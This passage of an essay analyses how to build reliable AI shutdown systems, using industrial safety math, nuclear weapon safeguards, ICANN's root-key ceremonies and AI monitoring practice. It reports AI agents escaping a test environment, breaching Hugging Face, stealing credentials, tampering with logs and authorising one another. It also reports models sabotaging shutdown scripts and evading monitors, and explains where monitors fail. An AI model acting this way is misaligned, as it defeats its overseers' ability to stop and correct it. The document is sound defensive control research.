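|---|---|---|
| The only one | λτ/2 = 1% | *s* = 0.01, or one in 100 years |
| Either of two | (λτ)²/3 = 0.013% | 2*s* = 0.02, or one in 50 years |
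| Both of two | λτ = 2% | about *s*²τ = 0.0001, or one in 10,000 years |
| Any two of three | (λτ)² = 0.04% | about 3*s*²τ = 0.0003, or one in 3,300 years |

Adding a second switch makes one kind of error much rarer and the other twice as common. The two-of-three design makes both errors rarer than a single switch does, which is why it is popular in industry. It requires two more switches and a device to count the votes. If one switch activates alone, nothing stops, but staff learn that the switch needs repair. Course notes from NTNU, a Norwegian technical university, therefore use separate terms for the false activation of one channel and a false trip of the whole safety function.

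PTQ cautions that its formulas are only for comparing designs. Lundteigen and Rausand assume that the switches are identical and independent, that staff test them all at the same time, and that faults arise at a constant rate. According to Control Global, a trade publication, assuming a constant rate suits electronic devices but is less accurate for mechanical ones. The formulas in the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) also include repair time and faults that equipment detects in itself.

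Repair time can matter more than the number of switches. In one of Lundteigen and Rausand's examples, a pair of switches has a failure probability of about 0.003% from hidden faults. If staff disconnect both switches during a month-long repair of one, the repairs add another 0.15%. A provider that takes its whole shutdown system offline to update it makes the same mistake.

### When one fault disables every switch

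The most doubtful assumption is that the switches fail independently. A common-cause failure is a single event or flaw that disables several supposedly separate safeguards at once. Engineers usually model it with a fraction β, the share of a switch's faults that also affect the others. Adding switches does not reduce these faults, so they contribute βλτ/2, as though the group were one switch with a fault rate of βλ.

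At β = 10%, shared faults contribute 0.1%. The either-of-two design now fails about 0.11% of the time instead of 0.013%, and the two-of-three design about 0.13% instead of 0.04%. Shared faults account for roughly 90% of the either-of-two failures and 75% of the two-of-three failures. The extra switches still make failure eight or nine times rarer than with one switch, compared with 25 to 75 times under the simple formulas.

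A β of 10% is not pessimistic. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed some 12,000 maintenance records from six oil and gas installations. It recommended values of 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment, compared with the 5% to 7% assumed in an industry handbook. For shutdown valves, the value rose from 5% to 12%. Some installations had no common-cause failures in certain kinds of equipment while others had many, so an average may be a poor guide to any one site.

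Even the βλτ/2 term may understate the two-of-three design's chance of failing to stop the AI, because a flaw that affects only two of the three switches is enough to disable it. In *Simplified formulae for complex architectures*, Groot (2025) doubles the common-cause term for two-of-three designs, which makes it 0.2% in this example.

Shared faults also make false stops more common. Ye's formula adds β*s*, or 0.001 a year, to the false-stop rate of any design in which at least two switches must act. The two-of-three design then has a false stop about every 800 years instead of every 3,300.

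More frequent tests reduce the risk from both shared and independent faults. A single switch tested monthly fails about 0.08% of the time, less often than two switches tested yearly with a β of 10%. This is encouraging for AI providers, who can presumably test a software control more cheaply than a refinery can test a valve.

In other ways software is worse than valves. A valve may wear out years before an identical one beside it, but a bug is in every copy of a program from the start. Three servers running the same shutdown program protect against a broken server, but their β for bugs in the program is close to 100%.

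The right design also depends on how costly a stop has become. Suppose a real emergency happens once in ten years, and a failed stop then does $100 billion of harm. With a single switch, the expected loss from failed stops is $100 million a year. If a false stop costs $1 billion, false stops add $10 million. Adding a second switch that can also stop the system on its own reduces the total from $110 million to about $31 million. But if society comes to rely on the model so much that a false stop costs $20 billion, the expected loss is $300 million a year with one switch and about $411 million with two. The second switch is then a mistake, even though neither the model nor the switches have changed. The two-of-three design has the lowest expected loss in both cases, at about $14 million and just under $40 million a year.

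All of these figures describe accidents. Engineers measure β from equipment that broke by itself, so it is a poor guide to the chance that an attacker who is looking for a shared flaw will find one. Suppose a provider buys three monitoring programs from three suppliers but updates the rules for all three through one server. An accident may disable that server once in a century. But if a hostile state has a 20% chance of breaking into it, the state has at least a 20% chance of being able to block a stop, however many monitors the provider buys.

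Attackers can also choose when a switch fails, whereas the averages above assume that faults arrive at random between tests. An attacker could disable a switch an hour before starting the emergency, even if it passed its test the day before.

Hauge and colleagues sort the causes of shared failure into design, environment, and operation and maintenance. An AI provider can use the same categories to look for what its safeguards have in common. Two controls may use the same software library, run in the same building, or depend on the same engineer, who could install the same faulty update on both.

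### Always and never

The conflict between these two errors is most extreme with nuclear weapons. The political scientist Peter Feaver called it the "always/never" dilemma. The weapons should always launch when a legitimate authority orders it and never otherwise, as the defence magazine War on the Rocks explains. The blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes another political scientist, Scott Sagan, who concluded that the military commands responsible for the weapons had been "asked to do the impossible".

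*One in a Million, Given the Accident*, a history by Weaver, an engineer at the American weapons laboratory Sandia, shows how safety conflicted with reliability in weapon design. Any device that prevents an accidental explosion is also one more part that can break and turn the weapon into a dud. When Sandia's engineers proposed adding sensing devices to missile warheads in the late 1950s, the Army objected that another switch would make the warheads less reliable.

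Counting safeguards can overstate safety when one accident can defeat several of them. In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One of the bombs had four safety mechanisms. According to an engineer's later memo, the break-up and fall damaged or activated three of them, and a single low-voltage switch prevented the explosion. If four safeguards each failed once in a hundred accidents, and their failures were independent, all four would fail together once in 100 million. The bomb's safeguards were not independent, because the sensors responded to the conditions of a real bombing run, and a bomb falling from a broken aircraft goes through some of the same conditions.

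In 1968 the US Defense Department required that a nuclear weapon involved in an accident have no more than a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear explosion. Nobody can stage enough accidents to test a device to that standard, so Sandia combined two subsystems that each fail no more than once in a thousand times. Weaver stresses that multiplying the two probabilities is legitimate only if the subsystems' causes of failure are independent, which is harder to achieve as a design becomes more complex.

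The resulting weapons contain "strong links", switches that block the path to the detonators until they receive a specific complicated signal, chosen because a fire, a crash or a short circuit is extremely unlikely to produce it. A wrong signal locks the switch permanently in the safe position. The weapons also contain "weak links", essential parts that fail early in a fire, so that the weapon becomes a dud before the heat can destroy its other protections.

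An AI shutdown order could copy the strong link's signal by using a pattern that no software fault or routine maintenance command is likely to produce by chance. But copying the permanent lock would be dangerous. A weapon that becomes a dud in a burning aircraft does its owner little harm, so the designers could let it lock in every doubtful case. A shutdown control that locked itself after one garbled order could no longer stop the model, and an attacker could send the garbled order on purpose.

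### How many keyholders should have to agree

Threshold authorisation applies the voting designs to people. An order is valid only if at least *k* of *n* designated keyholders approve it, usually with digital signatures that the receiving machine checks. An attacker has to capture *k* keys, by theft, bribery or threats, to forge an order. Blocking one requires disabling *n* − *k* + 1 keyholders, so that fewer than *k* remain.

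The table shows the effect with five keyholders. The last two columns assume that each keyholder is out of reach 10% of the time, that an attacker has a 1% chance of capturing any particular key, and that these events are all independent.

| Approvals needed | Keys to capture to forge an order | Keyholders to disable to block one | Chance that too few are in reach | Chance of a forged order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
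| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.001% | 4.9% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 41% | practically zero |

The number of keys needed to forge a stop and the number of people needed to block one always add up to *n* + 1, where *n* is the number of keyholders. Requiring one more approval therefore means an attacker needs one more key to forge a stop but one fewer person to block it. The only way to raise both numbers is to appoint more keyholders. Either attack requires capturing four keyholders when four of seven must approve, and five when five of nine must approve.

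Each extra approval also takes time. Suppose five keyholders would answer an emergency call after 2, 4, 9, 20 and 60 minutes. An order that needs one approval would be valid after 2 minutes, one that needs three after 9, and one that needs all five after 60. Nuclear-armed states have mostly chosen speed over additional approvals. Wellerstein (2020) finds that in practically every one of them a single head of state can order the use of nuclear weapons, and that this has raised doubts, particularly in the United States. American weapons also have permissive action links, which War on the Rocks describes as codes that must be entered correctly before a warhead arms. These protect against thieves and unauthorised officers, but not against a bad order from the president.

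The threshold could also vary with the cost of the stop. One keyholder might be allowed to pause the model for an hour, but extending the pause would require three. If 1,000 hospitals together lose $100 million a day without the model, a false one-hour pause costs about $4 million, and probably less if their doctors can wait. A thief with one key could cause at most that much damage, as long as the rules prevented the same key from ordering one pause after another.

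Threshold authorisation has two weaknesses that adding keyholders does not fix. First, it protects against stolen keys better than against deception, because five honest people looking at the same faked evidence may all approve the same wrongful order. Second, an attacker who can alter the program that counts the approvals needs no keys, so the provider has to guard that program at least as well as *k* of the keys.

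### The internet's root key

Threshold authorisation has had its longest public trial in protecting the domain name system, the internet's address book. Many computers that look up names check digital signatures to make sure nobody has forged the answers. These signatures form a chain that begins with one root key. An affiliate of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, keeps this key at two sites, in California and Virginia. About every three months, staff and outside keyholders meet at one of the sites for a "key ceremony", where they use the root key to sign the keys for the coming months.

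IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven keyholders to activate the device that holds the key. The keyholders must come from separate organisations with no ties to those that run the system. An attacker would have to capture three of them to reach the threshold, or disable five to prevent a ceremony at that site. The policy sets the same published PIN for every keyholder's card, so nobody can delay a ceremony by forgetting a PIN, and protection depends on who has the cards and who can enter the building.

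A separate group of seven holds shares of the key that unlocks the backups, and recovering the key takes five shares. Secret sharing is simplest with a threshold of two. The secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder gets one point on the line. Infinitely many lines pass through one point, so a single holder learns nothing about the secret, but two points determine the line and therefore the secret. A threshold of five uses a more complicated curve that takes five points to determine. Losing three of the seven shares would make recovery impossible, so each holder must prove once a year that they still have theirs.

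According to RIPE NCC (2020), Europe's internet address registry, the keyholders' cards are in deposit boxes inside one safe, and the device with the root key is in another. Both safes are in a room that takes two designated people to open. Every physical layer has to open before anyone can use the key, so if one fails to open, a legitimate ceremony can't go ahead.

One of them failed in February 2020. Staff on routine maintenance found a fault in a security mechanism the day before a ceremony in California, according to IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020). Davies (2020) told participants in *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* that the fault blocked access to one of the safes. The keyholders could not solve the problem because their approvals could not open a jammed lock. The Register (2020) reports that a locksmith spent two full working days drilling it out. In *Root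 KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC*, Davies (2020) then moved the start to about three days after the original time. Nobody lost service, because the organisers had left plenty of time before the old signatures expired. They also had a complete second site in Virginia. An AI provider facing the same fault in an emergency would have needed its second site immediately.

Two months later, pandemic border closures threatened to stop most of the keyholders from travelling at the same time, because ICANN recruits them from around the world to make collusion harder. ICANN's *Minutes* (2020) list four options. The first was to hold the ceremony as planned. The second was to hold it on another date with the three keyholders for the Virginia site who lived in the United States, but all three were needed, so one illness would have prevented it. The third was to hold it in California with only staff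 in the room. The fourth was to stop signing and ask network operators everywhere to turn off their checks, with a high risk of widespread outages.

ICANN chose the staff-only ceremony. Four keyholders sent in the keys to their deposit boxes and watched online while employees acted for them, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony*. When Davies first described the plan on a mailing list, he included the possibility of drilling the boxes open. Myasoedov (2020) replied that using the credentials without their holders "will shatter confidence" in the model. The prediction seems to have been wrong. ICANN's *Contingency Plans for 2021 Key Signing Key Ceremonies* calls the feedback "universally positive", though that is ICANN's own account. Face-to-face ceremonies resumed in 2022, according to a timeline from NOG.FI, a Finnish network operators'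 group. The disruption also delayed replacing the root key, which ICANN has scheduled for 11 October 2026.

Myasoedov nevertheless had a point about security. During that ceremony, the people in the room could have misused the key without winning over three independent keyholders. The only remaining safeguards were the auditor, the cameras and the remote witnesses. Any system that must keep working when its keyholders are unavailable needs such an exception, but an attacker who can trigger it has fewer keyholders to win over. The exception therefore needs as much protection as the ordinary rule. ICANN had about three months to work through its options in public, whereas a provider trying to halt a dangerous model would have to settle its exceptions in advance.

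### Stop commands and heartbeats

The root-key signatures also follow a heartbeat design. Like the chip licences, they expire unless someone renews them. Under IANA's policy, a signature lasts at most 21 days. ICANN expected the checks to start failing in July 2020 if nobody held a ceremony that spring, even without an attack or an order to stop.

Industrial safety circuits have long used a simpler version. PTQ's calculations assume a circuit that is "de-energised to trip", meaning that a current holds the valve open and the valve closes if the current stops. Cutting the wire therefore stops the process. If the circuit instead needed a current to close the valve, a cut wire would disable the protection and might go unnoticed until the next test.

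For an AI provider, cutting the channel likewise blocks a stop command, but it halts a model that needs a heartbeat to keep running. A stolen signing key has the opposite effects, as with chip licences, because a thief can forge a stop command or forge the heartbeat that keeps a model running.

Permissions can last for weeks, as with chip licences, or for seconds, as with OpenAI's Control Room. Longer permissions keep a service running through longer interruptions but delay a deliberate stop. If a provider wants a stop to take effect within one minute, a one-minute interruption will also shut down every hospital's service.

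ICANN gave itself more time in 2020 by producing nine months of signatures instead of three. Issuing permissions in advance makes a false stop less likely, but whoever holds them can keep the system running after the keyholders have changed their minds. ICANN therefore kept the later signatures locked away and released them on the normal schedule.

Combining the two designs limits what an attacker gains by cutting the channel. Suppose a model needs a new permission every day and also obeys a stop command at any time. In ordinary emergencies, the command works within seconds. If an attacker blocks it by cutting the channel, the model still stops within a day, when its permission expires. To cause a false stop, the attacker has to keep the channel closed for most of a day while the provider's staff try to reopen it. The combination does less against stolen keys. Someone who steals the key for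 stop commands can still order a false stop, and someone who steals the key for permissions can prolong a dangerous run, so both keys need a threshold.

A lower approval threshold makes a model harder to stop when it runs on a heartbeat, because the keyholders are approving its continued operation rather than a stop. If three of five keyholders must approve each renewal, any three can stop the model by refusing. If one approval is enough, all five must refuse, and a single captured key keeps the model running.

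### One switch or ten

A provider can also make its switch less valuable to attackers by dividing it. Instead of one switch for all 1,000 hospitals, it could build ten, each covering 100 hospitals, with separate keys and staff. An attacker who captured one could do $10 million of damage a day instead of $100 million. If breaking into each costs $20 million, as in the earlier example, a one-day outage would no longer justify the expense.

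However, a complete stop now needs all ten switches to work. If each fails 1% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all ten work is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. With 100 switches it is 37%. To get back to 99% with ten, the provider has to reduce the failure rate of each to 0.1%. Alternatively, it could install a pair of switches in place of each one, with either able to stop that share. At a β of 10%, this comes close to 99%, but the provider then has 20 switches to guard and test.

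How much this matters depends on what the remaining tenth of the system can do. On average, ten switches stop 99% of the service, the same as one switch. If the model is giving hospitals bad summaries, stopping nine-tenths of it prevents about nine-tenths of the harm, and the provider can deal with the last group by telephone. If the danger is an agent that can copy itself or break into other companies' servers, one group left running may do nearly all the damage, and splitting the switch then raises the chance of failure from 1% to about 10%.

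The division should therefore follow boundaries that contain harm, such as those between separate customers or unconnected regions. The ten controls also have to be different enough that an attacker can't reuse the first break-in. Ten copies of the same program would tend to work or fail together, which makes a complete stop more likely than the 90% figure suggests, but a flaw in one would expose all ten to attack. A master button that operates all ten would also expose them, and a provider may be tempted to add one the first time it has to make ten telephone calls in an emergency. Any master button needs a higher threshold than the individual switches.

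## Keeping the shutdown path independent of the AI it stops

Dividing a switch into ten parts protects a provider only if the parts have no shared weakness, and the AI can be that weakness. Suppose the provider in the running example uses its own model to watch for misbehaviour, write the software that carries stop orders, defend the company's network and summarise alerts for the duty staff. Even if the keyholders are honest and their keys are secure, they will learn of an emergency through the model, and their order to stop it will pass through code the model wrote.

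The provider can check whether each part of the shutdown path would still work if the model were hostile, and if it were off. A monitor that runs on the same model is unreliable in the first case, because a hostile model might not report itself. It fails in the second because switching off the model also switches off the monitor, just when staff need to confirm that nothing is still running. An AI tool that defends the network can fail the second check even if its model is trustworthy, because stopping the model leaves the network undefended.

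### How AI gets into the shutdown path

OpenAI's monitoring of its agents already depends heavily on AI. In October 2026 the company described a system that examines an agent's activity in three steps before any person sees it. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, small classifiers called activation probes first look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent reasoning and its use of tools. If something looks wrong, an investigative agent reconstructs events from the records, and it can write and run its own code to do so.

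The probes check every token, the fragment of text that a model produces at each step, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). People could not do this by hand. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

But any step can fail to pass on an alarm. If the probes catch 95% of serious incidents, and the reviewer and the investigator each pass on 90% of what reaches them, people hear about only 77%. OpenAI reduces this risk by sending the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes have cleared. This sample is unlikely to catch a single bad act, but if an agent misbehaves in 50 separate pieces of activity and the probes miss them all, there is a 92% chance that at least one goes to the reviewer. Advanced training runs and OpenAI's internal coding work go straight to the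 reviewer.

A new model can also weaken the alarm, even if no one changes the alarm itself. For example, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that leaves the intention out of its reasoning.

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* summarises a test that Anthropic published of its own AI monitoring. Anthropic ran the monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. It caught 8 attacks every time, 12 sometimes and 20 never. Running the monitor again would help with the 12 but probably not with the 20, because every run has the same blind spots. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so the monitor would not necessarily miss half of real incidents.

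AI also writes software at these companies. OpenAI's staff use coding agents, and the company was already monitoring most of that use before July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). People usually find a mistake in ordinary code when they run the program, but a mistake in shutdown code can stay hidden until the emergency. An AI reviewer might miss it too, since it may overlook the same things as a similar model that wrote the code. The provider can use AI-written code in its shutdown path, but people who understand that code need to read and test all of it first.

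For network security, OpenAI expects models to "soon drive most security work", including defence against other models. It already has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its research environment. Some reliance on AI for security is probably unavoidable, because attackers use AI too. But a model testing the restrictions on models from its own family might not report a weakness it found, and staff who had stopped looking for weaknesses themselves would be unlikely to notice.

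Staff also have to talk to each other during an emergency. In July the agents that broke into Hugging Face obtained working credentials for the company's internal messaging platform. An agent with such access could read the responders' plans or post false instructions. Even without a break-in, a duty team may rely on an AI assistant to find the right procedure or telephone number, and the assistant will stop working when the team shuts down the model it runs on.

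### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

OpenAI changed its response to alarms after the Hugging Face break-in. It now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams at any hour. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent could therefore keep running for about an hour after a monitor first flagged it, plus the 35 seconds that Control Room may take.

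The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual scanning inside its research network. Responders traced the scanning to agents in a hacking test. The agents were using a software-package server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. According to OpenAI, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Scanning may have seemed normal in a test of hacking. Under the new rule, if OpenAI had treated the alert as severe, staff would have had to pause the test even though they knew the cause, because the alarm was not false.

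Half an hour can still be too long. At 04:35 on 11 July, the agents uploaded a file to Hugging Face. Within three minutes, the file had caused one of the company's servers to expose internal settings, and by 05:04 the agents had shared the stolen credentials on their message board. A team that received an alert at the moment of the upload and used its full 30 minutes would have stopped the agents one minute too late to prevent them from sharing the credentials.

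The rule would have helped more on 19 July. An alert at 12:03 led OpenAI to discover what its agents were doing, but at 14:43 the agents were still able to read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from the company's own systems. If staff had identified the right test and paused it by 12:33, they would have acted more than two hours before the theft.

OpenAI has since replayed the recorded activity with its new monitoring. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their test environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is a large improvement, since no such monitor was running on those tests in July. But OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to help its monitoring recognise this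 kind of behaviour, so the replay is weaker evidence of how the monitoring would handle a different kind of incident.

OpenAI eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". As an intermediate step, it is working on a way to end a test automatically if on-call staff don't respond quickly. On 2 September it told two members of Congress, Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, that it was building automated shutdown capabilities. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not give them the logs of the July incident, so they could not use the logs to judge what an automatic system would have done.

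By November, an AI model was monitoring the actions of the model in training and could signal OpenAI's Control Room to end a job, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

Removing people from the decision saves up to half an hour, but then every false alarm from the monitor causes an unnecessary stop. Suppose a monitor examines a million pieces of activity a day and wrongly flags one in 100,000, or ten a day. If staff take 30 minutes to rule out each one, they spend five hours a day on false alarms. If the stop is automatic, ten jobs halt each day instead. A research laboratory can put up with that, but the hospitals in the running example could not if each false alarm shut down the model they all use.

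An attacker could also exploit the 30-minute rule. If someone triggered 200 convincing alarms at once, the staff could not clear them in time, and the rule would require them to pause all 200 activities. Exhausted staff might instead start dismissing alarms without checking them properly, which would help an attacker hide a real one.

People may also respond differently once they expect a machine to act. In OpenAI's September incident, the monitor flagged the model's internet access within 15 minutes, and someone began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But staff were counting on the automatic halt, which did not happen. If they had followed the 30-minute rule, they would have stopped the run within an hour of the model getting out.

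### Separating control from protection

A refinery has a control system that keeps temperature and pressure near their targets, and a safety system that shuts the process down if either leaves its safe range. Engineers keep the two systems separate because a faulty control system is one of the most likely causes of an emergency. If both rely on the same pressure sensor and it sticks at a normal value, the control system may let the pressure rise while the safety system detects nothing wrong.

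IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants, requires enough separation that a failure of the ordinary control system cannot compromise the safety system. In practice, the safety system usually has its own sensors, controller and valves. Designers may let the two systems share some parts if they can show that the risk is acceptable. The standard also bars them from assuming that the ordinary control system reduces a risk more than tenfold, unless they build it to the stricter requirements for safety systems.

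An AI provider could treat its AI monitor in the same way. A monitor that catches half of all serious incidents halves the risk, so it is worth having, but the provider still needs a safety system that works without it.

Such a system would need its own sources of information. The provider could count connections leaving its network or measure the servers' electricity use. The bank could compare its payments with the invoices they are supposed to settle. None of these checks relies on the model's account of what it is doing, although they would all miss harms that don't show up in network traffic, electricity use or payments.

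The part that carries out a stop should be small enough for people to understand completely. OpenAI put Control Room's check in the software that runs its models because that software has fewer and more uniform code paths, while research programs are numerous and change often. A program that looks up a job number on a stop list might need a few hundred lines, and two engineers could read it in an afternoon. They could also prove mathematically that it meets its specification. Researchers in Australia completed such a proof in 2009 for seL4, an operating-system core of fewer than 10,000 lines. Nobody can produce such a proof for a language model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

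However, a small program controls only what passes through it. The Insider reports that OpenAI constantly checks whether anyone is running models outside Control Room. Those checks are also part of the shutdown path, so they must be just as independent of the AI.

A data diode is a link that carries data in only one direction. A common type has a light source at one end of an optical fibre, a detector at the other and no return path. Some nuclear plants use data diodes to send readings to office networks, which can't send anything back. A stop controller could send its orders to the AI's servers over such a link, and no agent could use the link to break into the controller.

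But the controller would then receive no confirmation that its order had worked. Staff would have to get that confirmation from somewhere else, perhaps a meter on the power supply or a second one-way link that copied the servers' logs to another computer. The second link would keep anyone on that computer from sending instructions back to the agents, but an agent could still fill the logs with misleading text, which is a particular problem if another AI model reads them.

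The shutdown path also needs its own credentials. The 956 secrets that the agents read on 19 July included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Anyone holding these might be able to interfere with the monitoring. OpenAI had stored them in the same service as keys to the systems that the tool monitored, so a single break-in exposed both. The company now recommends several independent controls for each security goal, plus others to detect attacks on those controls. Agents had also tried to tamper with the logs of their work, but none of the attempts that OpenAI observed affected the versions that its monitors read.

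Separate credentials are of limited use if one person holds both sets. The engineers who need a training run to succeed should not be the only ones who can halt it, and a different team should install updates on the shutdown system. Outsiders can help test the separation. Axios reported that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

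A person can also unplug a cable or turn a key that no program controls. An agent can't reverse this over the network, but it may mislead the person beforehand, especially if the instruction to act arrives by company email. Physical action is slow when the model runs on thousands of servers in several countries. It makes sense as a last resort for a few machines or connections that the provider has chosen in advance.

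### When the recovery tools rely on the broken network

Facebook's outage on 4 October 2021 shows how easily an emergency tool can depend on the system it is meant to restore, although the outage involved neither AI nor an attacker. A faulty maintenance command disconnected the company's data centres. Facebook had a tool to check such commands and block dangerous ones, but a bug in the tool let this one through, according to Facebook (2021).

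A precaution then made the outage worse. Facebook's smaller sites give the rest of the internet the addresses of its servers. If a site can't reach the data centres, it is designed to treat its own connection as faulty and withdraw, so that requests go to a healthy site instead. On 4 October every site lost contact at once, so they all withdrew, and nobody could reach the address servers even though they were still working. An AI provider that uses a heartbeat could suffer a similar failure if all its servers got their permission over one network.

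Many of the tools Facebook's engineers would have used to investigate needed those same addresses, and the out-of-band network was also down. Employees lost email and internal messaging, and their digital badges no longer opened the office doors, according to Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021).

The engineers who went to the data centres then had to get past Facebook's own security. The buildings are hard to enter, and the equipment inside is hard to modify even with physical access. Facebook argued that better everyday protection was worth a slower recovery from a rare accident. That is reasonable for a social network, but delayed entry could do more harm at a provider that might have to stop a dangerous model within minutes. Such a provider might prefer to station someone with a key inside the building.

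Facebook presumably thought its out-of-band network was separate from its main one. The only convincing way to check is to switch off the main network and try to use the other. An AI provider can run a similar test by turning off all the AI tools its duty staff use and asking them to send a stop order. The staff may discover that they can't find the list of telephone numbers without the AI assistant.

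### Guarding the out-of-band channel

A shutdown channel that is separate from the AI can still be dangerous if the wrong people gain control of it. Most servers in data centres contain a baseboard management controller, a small computer with its own software and often its own network connection. Staff can use it to switch off the server or reinstall its software even if the main operating system has crashed. The controller could be very useful for stopping an AI system, since an agent that had taken over the operating system might still be unable to prevent it from cutting the power.

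In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw, CVE-2024-54085, in management software that several server manufacturers use. The flaw let an attacker take complete control of the management controller without a password. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* lists its severity as 10.0, the highest possible score.

According to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*, an attacker who controlled enough of these devices could force thousands of servers to restart endlessly, and operators might have to visit the machines to stop the restarts. Commands that raise the voltage could permanently destroy hardware. An attacker could presumably use the same access to turn a server back on after staff had shut it down, so the emergency channel could help an attacker cause an unauthorized shutdown or reverse a legitimate one.

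Eclypsium sells protection against such attacks, so it has an incentive to stress the danger. But CISA (2025), the American government's cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to be using. The agency added it on 25 June, three and a half months after a fix became available. Eclypsium says it was the first management controller flaw on the list.

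Repairs were slow partly because the software's maker, AMI, could not update customers' servers directly. Each server manufacturer first had to build the fix into its own product. The Hacker News (2025) quotes Eclypsium's warning that operators then had to take the devices out of service to install it. For an AI provider, repairing the emergency channel would mean a brief planned outage for some customers, and the more they depended on the model, the more tempted the provider would be to delay the repair.

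The flaw was that the controller gave special trust to requests that appeared to come from the server it managed, and attackers could imitate those requests. In an AI shutdown path, an agent may have taken over that server, so the controller should trust it least. The management network should accept connections only from a few dedicated computers, and the agents' own servers should have no route to it. The provider could also require a second person's approval for any command that affects more than, say, 50 servers.

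### Letting AI request a stop but never refuse one

Providers are unlikely to give up AI monitors, so they need a rule for how much authority a monitor should have. One possible rule would let an AI system request a stop, or begin a short one, but never refuse, delay or cancel a stop that a person has ordered. The system also could not restart anything.

OpenAI already uses something similar. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for a model that works on its own for long periods. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and may let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI set the monitor to be cautious at first and has since adjusted it to interrupt people less often.

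The benefit depends on what staff would notice without the AI. Suppose staff would spot 40% of emergencies in time by themselves, the monitor would spot 50%, and the two are independent.

| Who can stop the model | Emergencies that lead to a stop |
|---|---|
| People, without a monitor | 40% |
| People or the monitor | 70% |
| People, but only if the monitor agrees | 20% |
| People, who look only after the monitor alerts them | 50% at most |

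Giving the monitor a veto is worse than having no monitor. A veto would also carry risks that these percentages don't include. In experiments, some models have sabotaged their own shutdown mechanisms, as TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts* (2025) reports, and others have evaded AI monitors.

The last row shows how an AI can acquire a veto that nobody meant to give it. If staff investigate only what the monitor flags, it can prevent a stop by failing to flag a problem. An AI also gains a veto if it summarises the evidence and leaves out the alarming part, or if it manages the network that carries the shutdown order. For the rule to work, the provider has to let some alarms, such as customers' complaints and alerts from simpler security tools, reach people without passing through the AI. A security tool that monitored for unusual use of credentials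 led OpenAI to its agents on 19 July.

Restarts need particular care, because an AI system may accept permission from another. During the July attack, one agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because nobody had authorised it. Another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on. A monitor that can lift a stop might be persuaded in the same way.

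The rule does not prevent false stops. A monitor can be mistaken, and an attacker who can't forge a keyholder's signature may find it easier to feed the monitor misleading evidence. The provider can limit the damage by letting the monitor pause only one job or one customer's agent and requiring people to approve anything larger. But an agent that copies itself quickly might spread beyond the pause before people approve a larger one, so these limits protect the hospitals from false alarms but make some failed stops more likely.

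The provider also has to decide what happens if the monitor pauses something and nobody responds. If the pause ends automatically after an hour, an attacker only has to keep the staff busy that long. If it lasts until somebody lifts it, one false alarm on a holiday weekend could leave a hospital without its summaries for days. Research jobs should probably stay paused until somebody responds. For the hospital, it would be safer to keep calling people until somebody answers, and to have another way of producing the summaries in the meantime.

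Letting the user lift the pause, as OpenAI does, is convenient, but the user wants the work finished and may judge the alarm partly from the agent's own description of what it was doing. That risk seems acceptable when the agent has used the wrong command on the user's own files. If the agent may have broken into another company's systems, somebody with no stake in the task should decide whether to lift the pause.

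An emergency stop should not depend on the agent's cooperation, whoever orders it. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) tested whether text on a web page could halt an agent browsing the web to do something harmful. A website's owner might want to stop an agent this way because they have no access to the model or the servers that run it. The researchers tried four kinds of message, including a legal notice citing computer-crime laws, on several models and 550 harmful requests. They placed each message where the agent was certain to read it. In practice, an agent might never open the right page, so the results are an upper limit on how well such messages would work.

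Even so, the messages worked only some of the time, and success varied greatly between models. The researchers also tested the messages on agents doing 250 harmless tasks and found that every message interfered with these agents too. A shop that put such a message on its website might turn away a customer's shopping assistant and still fail to stop a thief's agent.

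## Who may order a shutdown

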